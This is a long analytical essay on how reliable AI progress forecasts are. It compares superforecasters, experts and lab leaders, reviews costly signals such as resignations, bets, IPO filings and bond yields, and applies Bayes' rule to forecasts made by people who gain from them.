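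Superforecasters did no better than experts at predicting language models' test scores. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute ran a tournament for 169 superforecasters and experts in subjects such as AI, climate and nuclear weapons. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the 38 questions, out of 172, that had known answers by 2025. Three of them asked about language models' scores on tests: MATH (competition mathematics), MMLU (multiple-choice questions on academic subjects) and QuALITY (reading long passages). The experts gave the actual results probabilities of 21.4%, 25% and 43.5% respectively, while the superforecasters gave them 9.3%, 7.2% and 20.1%.

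A fourth question asked when AI would win gold at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for the world's best school pupils. AI reached the gold-medal standard in July 2025. The experts had given this outcome a probability of 8.6%, and the superforecasters 2.3%. Across the four questions, the experts gave the actual outcomes an average probability of 24.6%, and the superforecasters 9.7%. Someone who trusted the superforecasters because they had less to gain from AI would have been more surprised by the results than someone who trusted the experts.

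Four questions about the same few years of progress are not independent tests, and over all 38 questions the two groups were about equally accurate. The forecasters also overestimated progress in some technologies. They expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to cost $3.50 to $4.50 a kilogram in 2024, but it cost $7.50. They also expected machines to remove at least 30 times as much carbon dioxide from the air as the machines actually did. Two simple rules, one assuming no change and the other extending the current trend, did as well as the individual forecasters.

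LEAP, the institute's later panel, has also underestimated the pace of AI progress. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, its survey asked what length of software task, on METR's measure, AI would be able to complete 80% of the time by the end of the year. The figure was 1.5 hours when the survey opened. The median forecast was 3.4 hours among experts, 3.5 among superforecasters and 3 among the public. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR published a result of 3 hours and 6 minutes for a preview of Anthropic's Mythos model, as the Forecasting Research Institute noted. That was already above the public's forecast and 18 minutes below the experts', with more than seven months of the year left.

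Forecasters also underestimated progress on FrontierMath's mathematics problems. LEAP's median expert had expected a score of 75% in 2030, but AI reached 94% by September 2026, according to *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026). Todd, a member of the panel, had forecast 97% for 2030, which was still more than three years too late.

Todd blames his own errors partly on misunderstanding how scores grow. Suppose a score rises from 2% to 4% in a year. A forecaster who expects two more points each year will predict 12% four years later. One who expects the score to keep doubling will predict 64%. Scores can't double forever, since they stop at 100%, but in the early years the second forecaster will usually be closer. Todd also hadn't known whether to trust a speed-up that began in 2024, so he assumed a pace halfway between the old trend and the new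 one, but the faster trend continued.

Forecasts of AI's effects have held up better than forecasts of its abilities. Most forecasters expected that AI would not have a large effect on employment or economic output by now, and Todd agrees that it hasn't. Revenue is an exception. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic's combined annualized revenue to reach $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it passed $100 billion in July.

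### Two Millennium problems

In 2000 the Clay Mathematics Institute offered $1 million for solving each of seven famous problems, known as the Millennium Prize Problems. In August and September 2025, LEAP asked its panel how likely AI was to solve one or substantially help to solve one. The median expert put the chance at 10% by 2027, 20% by 2030 and, as Murphy and colleagues reported, 60% by 2040. LEAP's *Wave 2* (2025) shows that a quarter of the experts put the chance at 50% or more by 2030, while a tenth put it at no more than 10% even by 2040.

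AI solved two of the problems within fifteen months. On 8 September 2026 OpenAI announced that its agents had settled the Navier–Stokes problem. The problem asks whether the equations for smooth fluid motion in three dimensions can break down, and the agents showed that they can. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math's $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) reports that 10,000 agents worked on the problem, and OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) includes a computer-checked proof in Lean.

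On 20 November, Levent Alpöge of Anthropic released his proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of prime numbers. He had worked on the proof with Claude for about six weeks. According to Techno-Science's *An AI solves the Riemann hypothesis* (2026), Lean's community certified the proof the next day, and the mathematician Michael Rubinstein repeated the checks at the University of Waterloo and found no errors.

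International Business Times' *Claude-Assisted Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) mentions that Anthropic went public the same week, so the company had a great deal to gain from the news. But that doesn't affect whether the proof is right, which anyone can check.

The experts are harder to score because LEAP's question counts a problem as solved only when the Clay Institute does. The institute waits until at least two years after publication and until mathematicians generally accept the solution. It took seven years to recognize the proof of the Poincaré conjecture, the only problem solved before 2026. The answer for 2027 will therefore be "no", even though AI finished the mathematics more than a year before the deadline. Clay's president, Martin Bridson, has not yet decided whether Alpöge should get the prize, because the prize's rules date from "a pre-AI era".

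In the Forecasting Research Institute's *A Professional Superforecaster Walks Us Through His AI Progress Forecasts*, Dan Mayland explains that he noticed the two-year rule and gave only 2% for 2027. The median expert gave 10%, so many of the others were probably forecasting whether AI would solve a problem rather than whether the prize would be awarded. If so, and if they thought the chance was the same every month, their forecasts imply about a 5% chance that AI would solve one of the problems by September 2026.

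An event given a 5% chance can happen without the forecast having been wrong. But AI Impacts' survey of December 2024 was further off, with a median date of about 2054 for AI solving a problem of this kind. Todd, who expected AGI early, had put the chance of a solution by the end of 2027 at 7%. Seventeen forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus gave a median of December 2035, though *When will AI solve a Millennium Problem* (2024) also requires the AI to work independently and a peer-reviewed journal to publish the proof. The Riemann proof might not meet the independence requirement, because Alpöge guided the work.

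A lab leader made a much better forecast. In January 2025 Hassabis said that DeepMind and a team of mathematicians were close to solving one of the problems and might need a year or a year and a half. The press later identified the problem as Navier–Stokes. OpenAI solved it ahead of DeepMind in September 2026, two months after his longer estimate ran out, so Hassabis was nearly right about when AI would be capable of it.

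LEAP's panellists disagreed about how much weight to give Hassabis's statement. Those who gave high probabilities often cited it as strong evidence, while those who gave low ones mostly ignored it or dismissed what companies say. One doubter cited the Clay Institute's president, who had said in June 2025 that AI was very far from being able to say anything serious about the problems. Mayland considered whether Hassabis was "a serious person", decided that he was worth listening to, and gave 40% for 2030, double the median.

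In this case, discounting the speaker who had something to gain made the forecast less accurate. Hassabis had a stake, but he also had relevant knowledge because he was describing his own laboratory's work. But this is only one case, and it stands out because his forecast came so close.

### Lab leaders' expired predictions

Most of the dates lab leaders have given for AGI have not yet arrived. The predictions that have expired are mostly short-range claims about what AI would do by the end of 2025. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) tracks 11 well-known predictions, and by September 2026 it had judged one correct and four wrong. The website is small and uses AI models to check its verdicts, so each verdict needs to be checked again.

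Three of the missed forecasts came from lab leaders. Musk predicted AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025, and on any ordinary reading he was wrong. Amodei predicted that AI would write 90% of code by then. He was wrong about the software industry as a whole, though a company that counted only its own code might have judged his forecast less harshly.

Altman predicted that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. The prediction is too vague to call wrong, because programmers were giving work to coding agents that year and Altman didn't say how many agents or how much work would count as joining.

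The fourth miss came from the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton, who said in 2016 that people should stop training radiologists because deep learning would outperform them within five years. AI Forecast Ledger marks this wrong because the number of American radiologists rose by 17.3%, from 30,723 to 36,024. The increase shows that his advice was bad, but a head count doesn't measure whether deep learning reads scans better than radiologists, which is what he forecast. The one hit, AI winning gold at the mathematics olympiad by 2025, came from a bet between two researchers, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Paul Christiano, rather than from a lab leader.

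Todd judges the lab leaders more kindly. He thinks they were the only group to be mostly too optimistic, and only slightly. He writes that anyone who assumed that whatever they promised in six months would take six to 18 months would have done well. Todd is not neutral, because critics accused his 2025 essay on AGI of repeating the companies' hype, and in defending the leaders he also defends himself. His rule is also based on short-range claims, and delays of a few months reveal little about forecasts of AGI, because whole steps towards it may still be missing.

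Forecasters are poor judges of their own records. Armstrong and colleagues asked volunteers to assess predictions that the inventor Ray Kurzweil had published in 1999. The predictions did surprisingly well, but Kurzweil's own assessment of them was very inaccurate. Todd cites an estimate that events have moved 70% to 90% as fast as in the scenario *AI 2027*, which calls for the same caution because it comes from the AI Futures Project, which wrote the scenario.

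The table puts the main forecasts side by side.

| Forecaster and year | Forecast | What happened | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simon, 1957 | Computer chess champion by 1967 | 1997 | 30 years too early |
| Simon, 1960 | Machines able to do any human work by 1980 | Not by the end of 2026 | At least 46 years too early |
| Good, 1962 | Intelligence explosion in about 1978 | Not by the end of 2026 | At least 48 years too early |
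| Computer scientists, 1972 | Human-level AI within 50 years (59% of them) | Not by 2022 | Too early |
| AI researchers, 2016 | High-school history essay in 2023 | 2023 | Right |
| AI researchers, 2016 | Theorems worthy of top journals in 2066 | By 2026 | 40 years too late |
| Superforecasters, 2022 | 2.3% chance of olympiad gold by 2025 | July 2025 | Too late |
| AI researchers, 2024 | Millennium-type problem in about 2054 | September 2026 | 28 years too late |
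| LEAP experts, 2025 | 75% on FrontierMath in 2030 | 94% by September 2026 | About four years too late |
| LEAP experts, 2025 | 20% chance of a Millennium problem by 2030, 60% by 2040 | September and November 2026 | Too late, though Clay has yet to rule |
| LEAP experts, 2026 | 3.4-hour software tasks by the end of 2026 | 3.1 hours in May | Probably too late |
| Hassabis, January 2025 | Millennium problem within 18 months | A rival solved it in 20 | Narrow miss, too early |
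| Musk | AI smarter than any human by the end of 2025 | No | Miss, too early |
| Amodei | AI writes 90% of code by the end of 2025 | Not across the industry | Miss, too early |
| Altman | Agents join the workforce in 2025 | Depends on the meaning of "join" | Too vague |

### Why milestones are not AGI

In the table's longest misses, the founders expected general intelligence too soon, while recent forecasters expected AI to master particular tasks later than it did. The same person could make both mistakes by expecting AI to take decades to master mathematics and then to master everything else soon afterward.

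Some of the founders of AI believed that a machine that mastered chess would have reached the core of human intellect. The computer that beat the world champion could do almost nothing else. The mathematical results of 2026 are better evidence of general ability than chess was, because the same kind of model also writes software and answers questions on most subjects. Even so, a proof of the Riemann hypothesis shows that forecasters were wrong about mathematics, and only suggests that they may be wrong about the rest of human work.

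Until AGI exists, forecasts of it can only be shown to be too early, whereas forecasts of milestones that AI has already reached can also be shown to be too late. Suppose that in each of the years 2000, 2010 and 2020, three people predicted when AGI would arrive, one saying in 10 years, one in 20 and one in 30. By the end of 2026, three of the nine predictions have failed, two that said 10 years and one that said 20. No 30-year prediction has failed, because none has come due. If AGI then arrived in 2029, the other six would all prove too late, three of them by one year.

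A list of failed AGI forecasts is a selected sample because it can include only early dates, even if forecasters as a whole were too cautious. AI Impacts makes a similar objection to Armstrong and Sotala, who had argued that recent predictions resemble the failed ones and so probably share their flaws. Fame skews the sample further, since people remember the *Life* quotation and have forgotten the 42% of computer scientists who expected a wait of more than 50 years.

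Recent lists of forecasts that proved too late can be biased in the opposite direction if their compilers pick the tasks on which AI did best. The tournament and the surveys are less open to this bias because their organisers chose the questions before anyone knew the answers. They are the strongest evidence in the table, and they mostly show AI gaining abilities sooner than forecasters expected. But in the tournament, accuracy on short-term questions had no consistent link with people's views of the risks to humanity by 2100, so a good record of forecasting AI test scores may not show whose views on AGI to trust.

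The tournament will produce one result about AGI itself. Participants estimated the chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom will affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, and superforecasters put it at 1% while the experts put it at 9%. Both groups will have been badly wrong if he does, though the experts less so. If he doesn't, the result will hardly distinguish between them, since both thought that outcome more than 90% likely.

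## What people do when their own money or career is at risk

A forecaster's record shows how accurate they have been, but not whether they believe the date they are giving now. What they do with their own money and career is better evidence of that. A costly signal is an act that someone would expect to lose by if they did not believe what they say. The economist Michael Spence made the idea famous in 1973 with the example of education. Employers can treat a degree as evidence of ability even if the course taught nothing useful, as long as less able students would have found it harder to finish.

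An act is good evidence that someone believes AGI is near if a person who didn't believe it would not do the same. Suppose a person gives a probability p to AGI being near. To act, they must give up something worth C to them. In return they get side benefits S, such as fame or profit, whether or not AGI is near, and a further benefit V if it is. They will act if pV + S is greater than C. For someone who is sure that AGI is far off, p is zero, so they will act only if S alone is greater than C. The act is therefore good evidence of belief when C is greater than S, though a sincere person may still be wrong.

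### Resigning to warn

Geoffrey Hinton left Google in May 2023 to talk about the dangers of AI without worrying about the effect on the company. He had once thought that AI smarter than people was 30 to 50 years away, but now said 5 to 20, without much confidence. He risked little by leaving, because he was 75 and gave his age as another reason to go. But he also had little to gain from pretending, because he was already one of the most famous scientists in the field and was telling people that he partly regretted his life's work.

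Daniel Kokotajlo took a much larger financial risk when he left OpenAI in April 2024. The company asked departing staff to promise never to criticise it, and those who refused could lose shares they had already earned. Kokotajlo refused, although he estimated that his shares made up about 85% of his family's wealth. *The New York Times* valued the shares at about $1.7 million. OpenAI dropped the threat after journalists reported it, and he kept the shares, but he could not have counted on that when he refused.

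Kokotajlo said he had lost confidence that OpenAI would behave responsibly around the time of AGI, a worry that would be much less urgent if AGI were decades away. His willingness to give up most of his savings for the freedom to criticise the company is strong evidence that he meant what he said, since few people would do that unless they thought the criticism mattered. However, because he kept the shares, we can't tell from his later forecasts whether people change their timelines when they lose their stake.

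The case of Jacob Coxon, who resigned from Anthropic in September 2026, is less clear. Jones (2026), in *Tech Bros Cry Wolf*, dismisses his warning as "criti-hype" and complains that interviewers seldom asked him for evidence. Coxon was 28 and little known, so he had more to gain from fame than Hinton did. How much he gave up by leaving ten weeks before Anthropic's shares began trading depends on how many shares he had already earned and could keep. His resignation is moderate evidence that he was sincere and weak evidence for Jones's suspicion that such warnings are advertising, because he had just given up his salary from the company that his warning would have advertised.

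Resignations reveal little about what most staff believe. Anthropic had about 5,300 employees at the end of September, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1*. Employees may stay because they expect AGI soon or because the job pays well. Someone who leaves because they think the talk of AGI is overblown will probably take another job, and broadcasters are unlikely to interview them about why they left.

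### Public bets

A bet with clear terms requires both sides to say what would count as AI arriving, and its odds show how confident each side ought to be. The table gives the terms of four bets on AI.

| Who expects AI sooner, and who later | Event and deadline | Stakes |
|---|---|---|
| Ray Kurzweil, Mitchell Kapor (2002) | A computer passes the Turing test by 2029 | $10,000 each, for charity |
| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Bryan Caplan (2017) | AI ends the world before 2030 | Caplan paid $100 at once and gets back $200, adjusted for inflation, if the world survives |
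| Eliezer Yudkowsky, Paul Christiano (2022) | AI reaches gold standard at the mathematics olympiad by 2025 | Reputation only |
| Miles Brundage, Gary Marcus (2024) | AI can do eight of ten hard tasks by the end of 2027 | Brundage risks $20,000 to win $2,000, for charity |

In his bet with Marcus, Brundage, a former OpenAI policy researcher, stands to lose ten times as much as Marcus does, so the terms make sense only for someone at least 91% sure of winning. This is a bold position, because the tasks include writing books good enough for a Pulitzer Prize and making discoveries worthy of a Nobel. But the loser's money goes to charity, and a public argument with Marcus also brings attention, so Brundage might have accepted the terms with less confidence than the odds imply.

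Caplan, an economist, had to pay Yudkowsky in advance because Yudkowsky couldn't collect his winnings if the world ended. The bet therefore works like a loan. Yudkowsky received $100 and will owe $200, adjusted for inflation, 13 years later if the catastrophe hasn't happened. That is an interest rate of about 5.5% a year above inflation. If he could otherwise have borrowed at 2% above inflation, he should have accepted only if he put the chance of catastrophe at 35% or more. But someone paying credit-card rates could have accepted the bet just to borrow more cheaply, without believing in the catastrophe.

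Such small sums are weak evidence. Someone who wanted to advertise a belief would hardly mind losing $200, and even $20,000 is small compared with the value of a reputation as a forecaster. The olympiad bet put only reputations at risk, and Yudkowsky won it, though he had only put the chance of gold at 16% or more, against Christiano's 8%.

Refusing a bet is even weaker evidence of what someone believes. In 2024 Marcus offered Elon Musk $1 million that AI would not be smarter than any human by the end of 2025, as Musk had predicted. Musk did not take the bet, which he would have lost. His silence is consistent with private doubt, but $1 million is too little to matter to someone with hundreds of billions of dollars. People who expect AGI to make everyone rich also have a good reason to refuse such bets, because they would expect to need the money less if they won.

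### Spending on data centres

AI companies risk far larger sums on their expectations. Anthropic has committed to about $895.4 billion of purchases and leases, nearly all for computing, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). About $69.8 billion of that falls due within twelve months. CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* reports that the company must make many of these payments regardless of how much of the capacity it uses. If its leaders privately expected demand for AI to stall, they would be signing contracts that could bankrupt the company.

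The contracts make sense without AGI, though. Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $16.96 billion, or about $68 billion a year, and had grown by 47% in three months. Spread evenly over eight years, the commitments would cost about $112 billion a year. Revenue would have to rise by about two-thirds to cover that, which would take less than five months at the third quarter's pace. Anthropic has other costs, and has warned investors that its growth may slow sharply. But its leaders need only expect businesses to keep buying much more help with software and office work, the source of much of its growth.

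Much of the money at risk also belongs to other people. Anthropic's share offering raised $81.3 billion from the public. Another $26 billion came from AMD, Broadcom, Alphabet, Microsoft, Nvidia and TSMC, all of which make chips or rent out computing power. They may get some of their investment back as orders, so they are not simply betting that Anthropic is right about AI. The founders cannot sell their shares for up to a year, and would lose a fortune if the price collapsed in that time. But such restrictions are routine when a company lists, and a founder who doubted that AGI was near would have accepted them too.

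Buyers of the shares are risking their own money, but they may be betting only on profits, or on reselling at a higher price. Axios' *SpaceX not the behemoth everyone thought* (2026) reports that SpaceX wanted a valuation of $1.75 trillion, nearly 94 times its 2025 revenue of $18.67 billion. Investors who paid that must have expected enormous growth, but some of them expected it from rockets and satellites, not from Musk's AI business, xAI.

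Spending on safety would be better evidence that a company believes its own warnings than spending on new models, because safety brings in less money. In a sample week in July, Anthropic used 6% of its computing power for AI research and development on safety, according to The Indian Express' *$2 trillion valuation, catastrophic AI risks*. That looks low for a company whose staff talk about extinction within ten years, though fear of losing to less careful rivals could also explain it.

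Slowing down would cost a company far more. Bloomberg's *Global Capitalism Bets It All on AI Future Alarming Voters* (2026) reported that in June, days after filing confidentially to sell shares, Anthropic suggested that the world might benefit from slower AI development if its competitors around the world agreed. A company gives up nothing by making this offer unless the others accept, so one that did not believe in the danger could make it too. Mowshowitz concludes from the share-listing documents that Anthropic will not slow down alone.

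### What companies tell investors

A company that sells shares to the American public must first file a registration statement, and buyers can sue if it contains a false statement about something important. The company can be liable even for an honest mistake. A 1995 law protects many corporate forecasts from such lawsuits, but not forecasts made in a company's first share offering. The Supreme Court ruled in 2015 that an opinion can count as false if the company does not really hold it, but not just because it turns out to be wrong. Executives therefore take a bigger legal risk by exaggerating in a registration statement than in an interview.

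SpaceX's filing was far more cautious about data centres in orbit and settlements on Mars than Musk had been in public, according to Reuters' *SpaceX says unproven AI space data centers may not be commercially viable* (2026). That is a good reason to discount his interviews, though the comparison does not cover AGI dates.

Companies also have a reason to sound too cautious. US law requires an IPO filing to include a section on risks, which protects the company from later lawsuits, so lawyers risk little by adding a warning and may risk a great deal by omitting one. In September, Semafor's *How do you price the end of the world?* (2026) raised the question of how Anthropic's lawyers would deal with the possible end of civilisation. The lawyers wrote that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks" to humanity, in a section that is 93 pages long, according to CBS News' *Anthropic's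 IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*. Jay Ritter, an expert on share offerings at the University of Florida, told CBS that long lists of risks are common. Anthropic's own staff were discussing extinction in public, so the lawyers would have included it even if they thought it absurd.

The claims that make a company look valuable are more informative. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic’s IPO pitch embraces AI’s promise and peril*, Anthropic told investors about "Powerful AI" that "can exceed top human experts across nearly all cognitive domains" and work for weeks with little or no human help. In the draft that The Indian Express describes, Anthropic ranked AI's effect on the economy above that of industrialisation, electricity and the internet, which is roughly what transformative AI means. So Anthropic's lawyers were willing to defend the claim that transformative AI is coming. But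 the claim has no date, so an investor would find it very hard to prove wrong, and the company also wrote that it "cannot assure" anyone of success, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Anthropic says its goal is to help humanity* (2026).

Anthropic came closer to giving a date when it amended the filing on 2 November. ENTER.CO's *Anthropic* quotes the company as writing that it might "imminently" reach a threshold in its own safety policy, defined as a doubling of the usual rate of AI progress with AI as a plausible cause. Anthropic based this on its internal estimates and its expectations of future models, and admitted that it had previously noticed a significant acceleration only after it had happened.

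This passage is the best evidence in any of the filings that people inside a lab believe what they tell the public. It appears among the risks, where a company loses little by warning too much. But it also makes the company more attractive to some investors, and it refers to internal estimates that a court could order Anthropic to produce, so inventing them would have been reckless. The claim is modest, though, because METR had already estimated a speed-up of nearly that size at Anthropic.

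Anthropic's co-founder Jack Clark went much further in an interview for Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), where in May he put the chance that an AI will fully train its own successor by the end of 2028 at more than 60%. Doubling the speed of research falls far short of doing it without human researchers, and Anthropic wrote in *When AI builds itself* that AI able to design its successor alone was "not inevitable". Mowshowitz nevertheless thinks the filing makes such self-improvement the core of the business plan, because Anthropic told investors that it would lose to its rivals without it. The filing therefore supports the belief behind Clark's forecast much better than it supports his date.

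Mowshowitz also thinks that Anthropic played down the danger in the document it wrote for investors and tried to sound like a normal company. This counts against the theory that talk of extinction is a sales pitch, because if Anthropic's leaders thought that fear attracted investors, they would have had good reason to emphasise the danger there.

### Interest rates

Investors have to guess what the future will be like when they decide how much to pay for a long-term bond, even if they never talk about AI. The economists Trevor Chow, Basil Halperin and J. Zachary Mazlish argue that real interest rates, meaning rates after inflation, should rise if investors expect transformative AI. People who expect to be much richer in ten years have less reason to save now and more reason to borrow, and people who expect to be dead by then have no reason to save. In both cases, borrowers have to offer higher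 rates to attract lenders.

A standard formula in economics makes this more exact:

r ≈ ρ + x + γg − ½γ²σ²

Here r is the real interest rate, ρ is how impatient people are, and g is the expected growth of consumption. γ measures how quickly an extra dollar loses value to people as they get richer, and x is the yearly chance that money becomes worthless, through extinction or unlimited abundance. The last term lowers the rate because people save more when they face more uncertainty, σ.

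Suppose that ρ is 1%, γ is 1, growth is 2% and the other terms are negligible, so the real rate is 3%. If investors come to expect growth of 10%, the rate should rise to 11%. If they instead expect growth to stay at 2% but see an 8% chance of extinction every year, the rate should also rise to 11%. A high rate would therefore show that investors expected something extraordinary, but not whether they expected it to be good or bad.

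In 2023 Chow and his co-authors concluded from low long-term interest rates that investors did not expect transformative AI soon. Real yields on 30-year US government bonds were still below 3% at the end of 2025, which is hard to reconcile with a general expectation of explosive growth. But investors may still see a sizeable chance of it, though less than even. An investor who sees a 20% chance that money will be worthless in 30 years should pay 20% less for a bond that matures then. That discount raises the bond's annual yield by only about 0.7 percentage points, which is easy to miss among the other influences on interest rates.

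Studying how yields change when AI news arrives avoids some of this difficulty. In *Do Markets Believe in Transformative AI?*, Andrews and Farboodi (2026) examined US government bonds around 30 dates between November 2022 and December 2025 when Anthropic, Google, OpenAI or xAI released a major model. They chose bonds because a rise in an AI company's shares may reflect only its expected profits, whereas a government bond has no direct connection with AI. To check whether chance could explain the results, they compared the release dates with random dates in the same years.

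Long-term bond yields fell after new AI models were released, by more than 0.1 percentage points on average for some bonds, and stayed lower for about six weeks. If each new model had persuaded investors that explosive growth or extinction was closer, yields should have risen. Andrews and Farboodi found that yields fell mainly when forecasters on Metaculus moved their date for AGI earlier around the time of a release, so investors do seem to have been reacting to news about AI progress.

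In the simplest version of the theory, the average release lowered expected growth by 0.049 percentage points a year, or lowered the yearly chance of an extreme outcome by 0.098 points. These numbers are suspiciously large, because if all 30 effects had been permanent, they would have lowered expected growth by about 1.5 points in three years, which is most of the growth a rich country normally has. Investors may have expected AI to disappoint, or they may have become less afraid of catastrophe. Andrews and Farboodi favoured these two explanations in an earlier version of the paper.

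Yields could also fall if investors expect faster growth. If AI mainly enriches people who already own a lot of shares, they may save most of their gains and buy more bonds, which would lower yields. Howard Kung and James Paron, who contributed to thetwocents' *U.S. Treasury Investors' Massive Bet on AI*, suggest that faster growth would raise tax revenue and make the US government a safer borrower, so investors would accept a lower rate from it. *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* (2025) adds a complication, reporting that yields fell around releases of closed models but rose around releases of open ones, which anyone can download. Andrews and Farboodi say their data cannot show which explanation is right.

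The bond market is therefore moderate evidence that investors take AI seriously and fairly good evidence that most of them did not expect explosive growth soon. It provides almost no evidence about which year AGI will arrive. Its advantage over interviews is that investors lose money if they misjudge the future. A rise of one percentage point in yield would cut the price of a 30-year bond that pays nothing until it matures by about 26%. Anyone who correctly expected transformative AI before other investors did could therefore make a large profit by betting against such bonds.

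That profit depends on other investors changing their minds in time. Someone who bets against bonds in 2026 because they expect AGI in 2029 may have to pay interest for years before prices move, and the profit would be useless if AI caused human extinction. Pension funds and central banks also hold many government bonds for reasons unrelated to their views on AI. Investors can also be wrong, as LEAP's experts and superforecasters were about mathematics, even when they have a strong incentive to be right.

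## How to weigh a forecast from someone who gains by it

Most people who hear a lab leader say AGI is near know nothing about the leader's share sales or private bets. They have only the leader's claim, and they know the leader gains if others believe it. They can use Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability given new evidence, to work out how far the claim should change their minds.

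### Bayes' rule in odds form

The odds on a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false, so a probability of 30% means odds of 30 to 70, or about 0.43. To take account of new evidence, multiply the odds by the likelihood ratio, which is how much more probable the evidence is if the claim is true than if it is false:

new odds = old odds × P(evidence if the claim is true) / P(evidence if the claim is false)

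Dividing the new odds by one plus the new odds turns them back into a probability.

A listener might think a clearly defined breakthrough has a 30% chance of coming within five years. A lab leader then says that it is near. The listener guesses that the leader would say this 95% of the time if it were true and 80% of the time if it were not. The likelihood ratio is 0.95/0.80, or about 1.19, which raises the odds from 0.43 to 0.51 and the probability from 30% to 34%.

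Counting cases gives the same answer. In 1,000 situations like this one, the breakthrough is near in 300, and the leader says so in 285 of them. It is not near in the other 700, but the leader says it is near in 560 of them. The listener therefore hears "near" 845 times, and the claim is true in 285 of those, or 34%.

A forecaster with no stake might say "near" 60% of the time when transformative AI is near and 20% of the time when it is not. Her likelihood ratio is 3, so hearing her say "near" increases the listener's estimate from 30% to 56%. She misses 40% of real breakthroughs and the leader misses only 5%, but she is still the better guide because she raises far fewer false alarms.

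| Speaker | Statement | Likelihood ratio | 30% becomes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lab leader | "Near" | 1.19 | 34% |
| Lab leader | "Not near" | 0.25 | 10% |
| Forecaster with no stake | "Near" | 3 | 56% |
| Forecaster with no stake | "Not near" | 0.5 | 18% |

If someone would say "near" whatever the facts, their statement has a likelihood ratio of 1. It is not evidence for or against the breakthrough, so the listener stays at 30%. A listener who drops to 15% because the speaker is obviously selling something commits the genetic fallacy.

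### Where the percentages could come from

The 30% is invented, but it is not far from what forecasters have said. 80,000 Hours, a nonprofit that gives career advice, reports in its review *Shrinking AGI timelines* that in February 2026 forecasters on Metaculus gave AGI a 25% chance by 2029 and 50% by 2033. That suggests nearly 40% for the five years to the end of 2031. The answers from LEAP's experts imply only about 20% by 2039. The two groups defined AGI differently, so a listener who wants a starting figure has to choose the forecast whose definition is closest to the claim.

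Borrowing a figure this way risks double counting. Forecasters on Metaculus read the news too, so their 25% already includes whatever weight they gave to lab leaders. A listener who raises that figure because of an interview the forecasters had already read counts the interview twice.

The leader's 80% is a false-alarm rate. In principle, anyone could measure it by collecting the occasions when lab leaders were asked about a breakthrough that then failed to arrive within five years, and counting how often they had called it near. Few such forecasts about AGI have expired, so the sample would be small. Nobody can measure the 95% directly, because AGI has not arrived. A listener would have to estimate it from lesser breakthroughs, such as this year's results in mathematics, and assume that leaders talk about AGI in the same way.

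A simple model of the leader can also produce both percentages. In this model, the leader privately expects the breakthrough in 80% of the cases where it is near and in 20% of the cases where it is not. When they privately doubt it, they still call it near three times out of four, to please investors or keep up morale. If the breakthrough is near, they therefore say so in 95% of cases, which is the 80% where they believe it plus three-quarters of the other 20%. If it is not near, they still say it is in 80% of cases, which is the 20% where they believe it plus three-quarters of the other 80%.

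In this model the leader knows more than the forecaster, and a listener who knew the leader's private opinion would move from 30% to 63%. The leader's habit of promotion keeps most of that information from the public. A leader who is sincerely self-deceived has no separate private opinion, but the listener's calculation is the same because it uses only how often the leader says "near" in each case.

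The table shows what happens to the listener's 30% if the guesses about the leader are wrong.

| Leader says "near" if true | Leader says "near" if false | 30% becomes, after "near" | 30% becomes, after "not near" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 80% | 34% | 10% |
| 95% | 90% | 31% | 18% |
| 95% | 60% | 40% | 5% |
| 95% | 40% | 50% | 3% |
| 99% | 80% | 35% | 2% |
| 90% | 80% | 33% | 18% |

The estimate after a leader says "near" depends mainly on the rate of false alarms, and it stays close to 30% for a leader who nearly always says "near". The estimate after "not near" is much less reliable, because it depends on a guess about how often a leader would deny a breakthrough that really was near. Changing that guess from 1% to 10% moves the estimate from 2% to 18%, so the 10% estimate in the main example means only "a good deal lower than 30%".

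A listener's starting estimate matters more than what the leader says. A listener who began at 10% would end at 12%, and one who began at 60% would end at 64%. Both would have updated correctly on the same interview, but they would still disagree about as much as before.

### Statements against interest

In the example, "near" from the leader raises the probability by 4 points, and "not near" lowers it by 20. A leader who gains from early dates has no reason to say "not near" unless they believe it, so in the model the statement is as strong as evidence as the leader's private doubt, with the same likelihood ratio of 0.25 (20% divided by 80%). American courts reason in a similar way when they admit certain second-hand statements because the person who made them stood to lose by them.

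Statements that truly go against the speaker's interest are hard to find, because most speakers have more than one interest. In September 2026 Shane Legg of DeepMind rejected Brockman's and Huang's claims that AGI had arrived, according to 凤凰网's *DeepMind联合创始人警告：AI能力不能跑在安全前面* (2026). The model in question, GPT-6 Astra, belongs to a rival, and Google gains nothing if the world believes that OpenAI reached AGI first. Legg's denial is therefore not clearly against his interest, even though he has spent his career trying to build AGI. He doubted that Astra met OpenAI's own definition of AGI, and this argument is more useful than his verdict because anyone can compare the model with the definition.

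Sundar Pichai, the head of Google, is a better candidate for someone whose forecast goes against his own interest. Many people in AI expect recursive self-improvement (RSI) to lead to transformative AI. Big Technology's *Far from RSI?* reports that Pichai told a podcast in October that "we are pretty far from the end state of RSI". Google's shareholders are partly paying for that end state. According to The Next Web, DeepMind's chief strategy officer, Jasjeet Sekhon, has called RSI "a key component of the AI investment thesis" and admitted that AI revenue does not yet support the spending.

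But Pichai also had something to gain from caution. A month earlier, the congressman Ro Khanna had announced a bill to ban self-improving AI (iXBT, *Google заявляет о самоулучшающемся ИИ. Собственный отчёт компании не видит ускорения*, 2026), and a company that is far from building such AI looks less in need of a ban. Pichai also denied only that AI would soon improve itself without humans. In the same interview, he said that agents were already helping researchers build new models. His remark is moderate evidence against full automation in the next year or so, but weak evidence about the next five years.

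### Ten leaders with one motive

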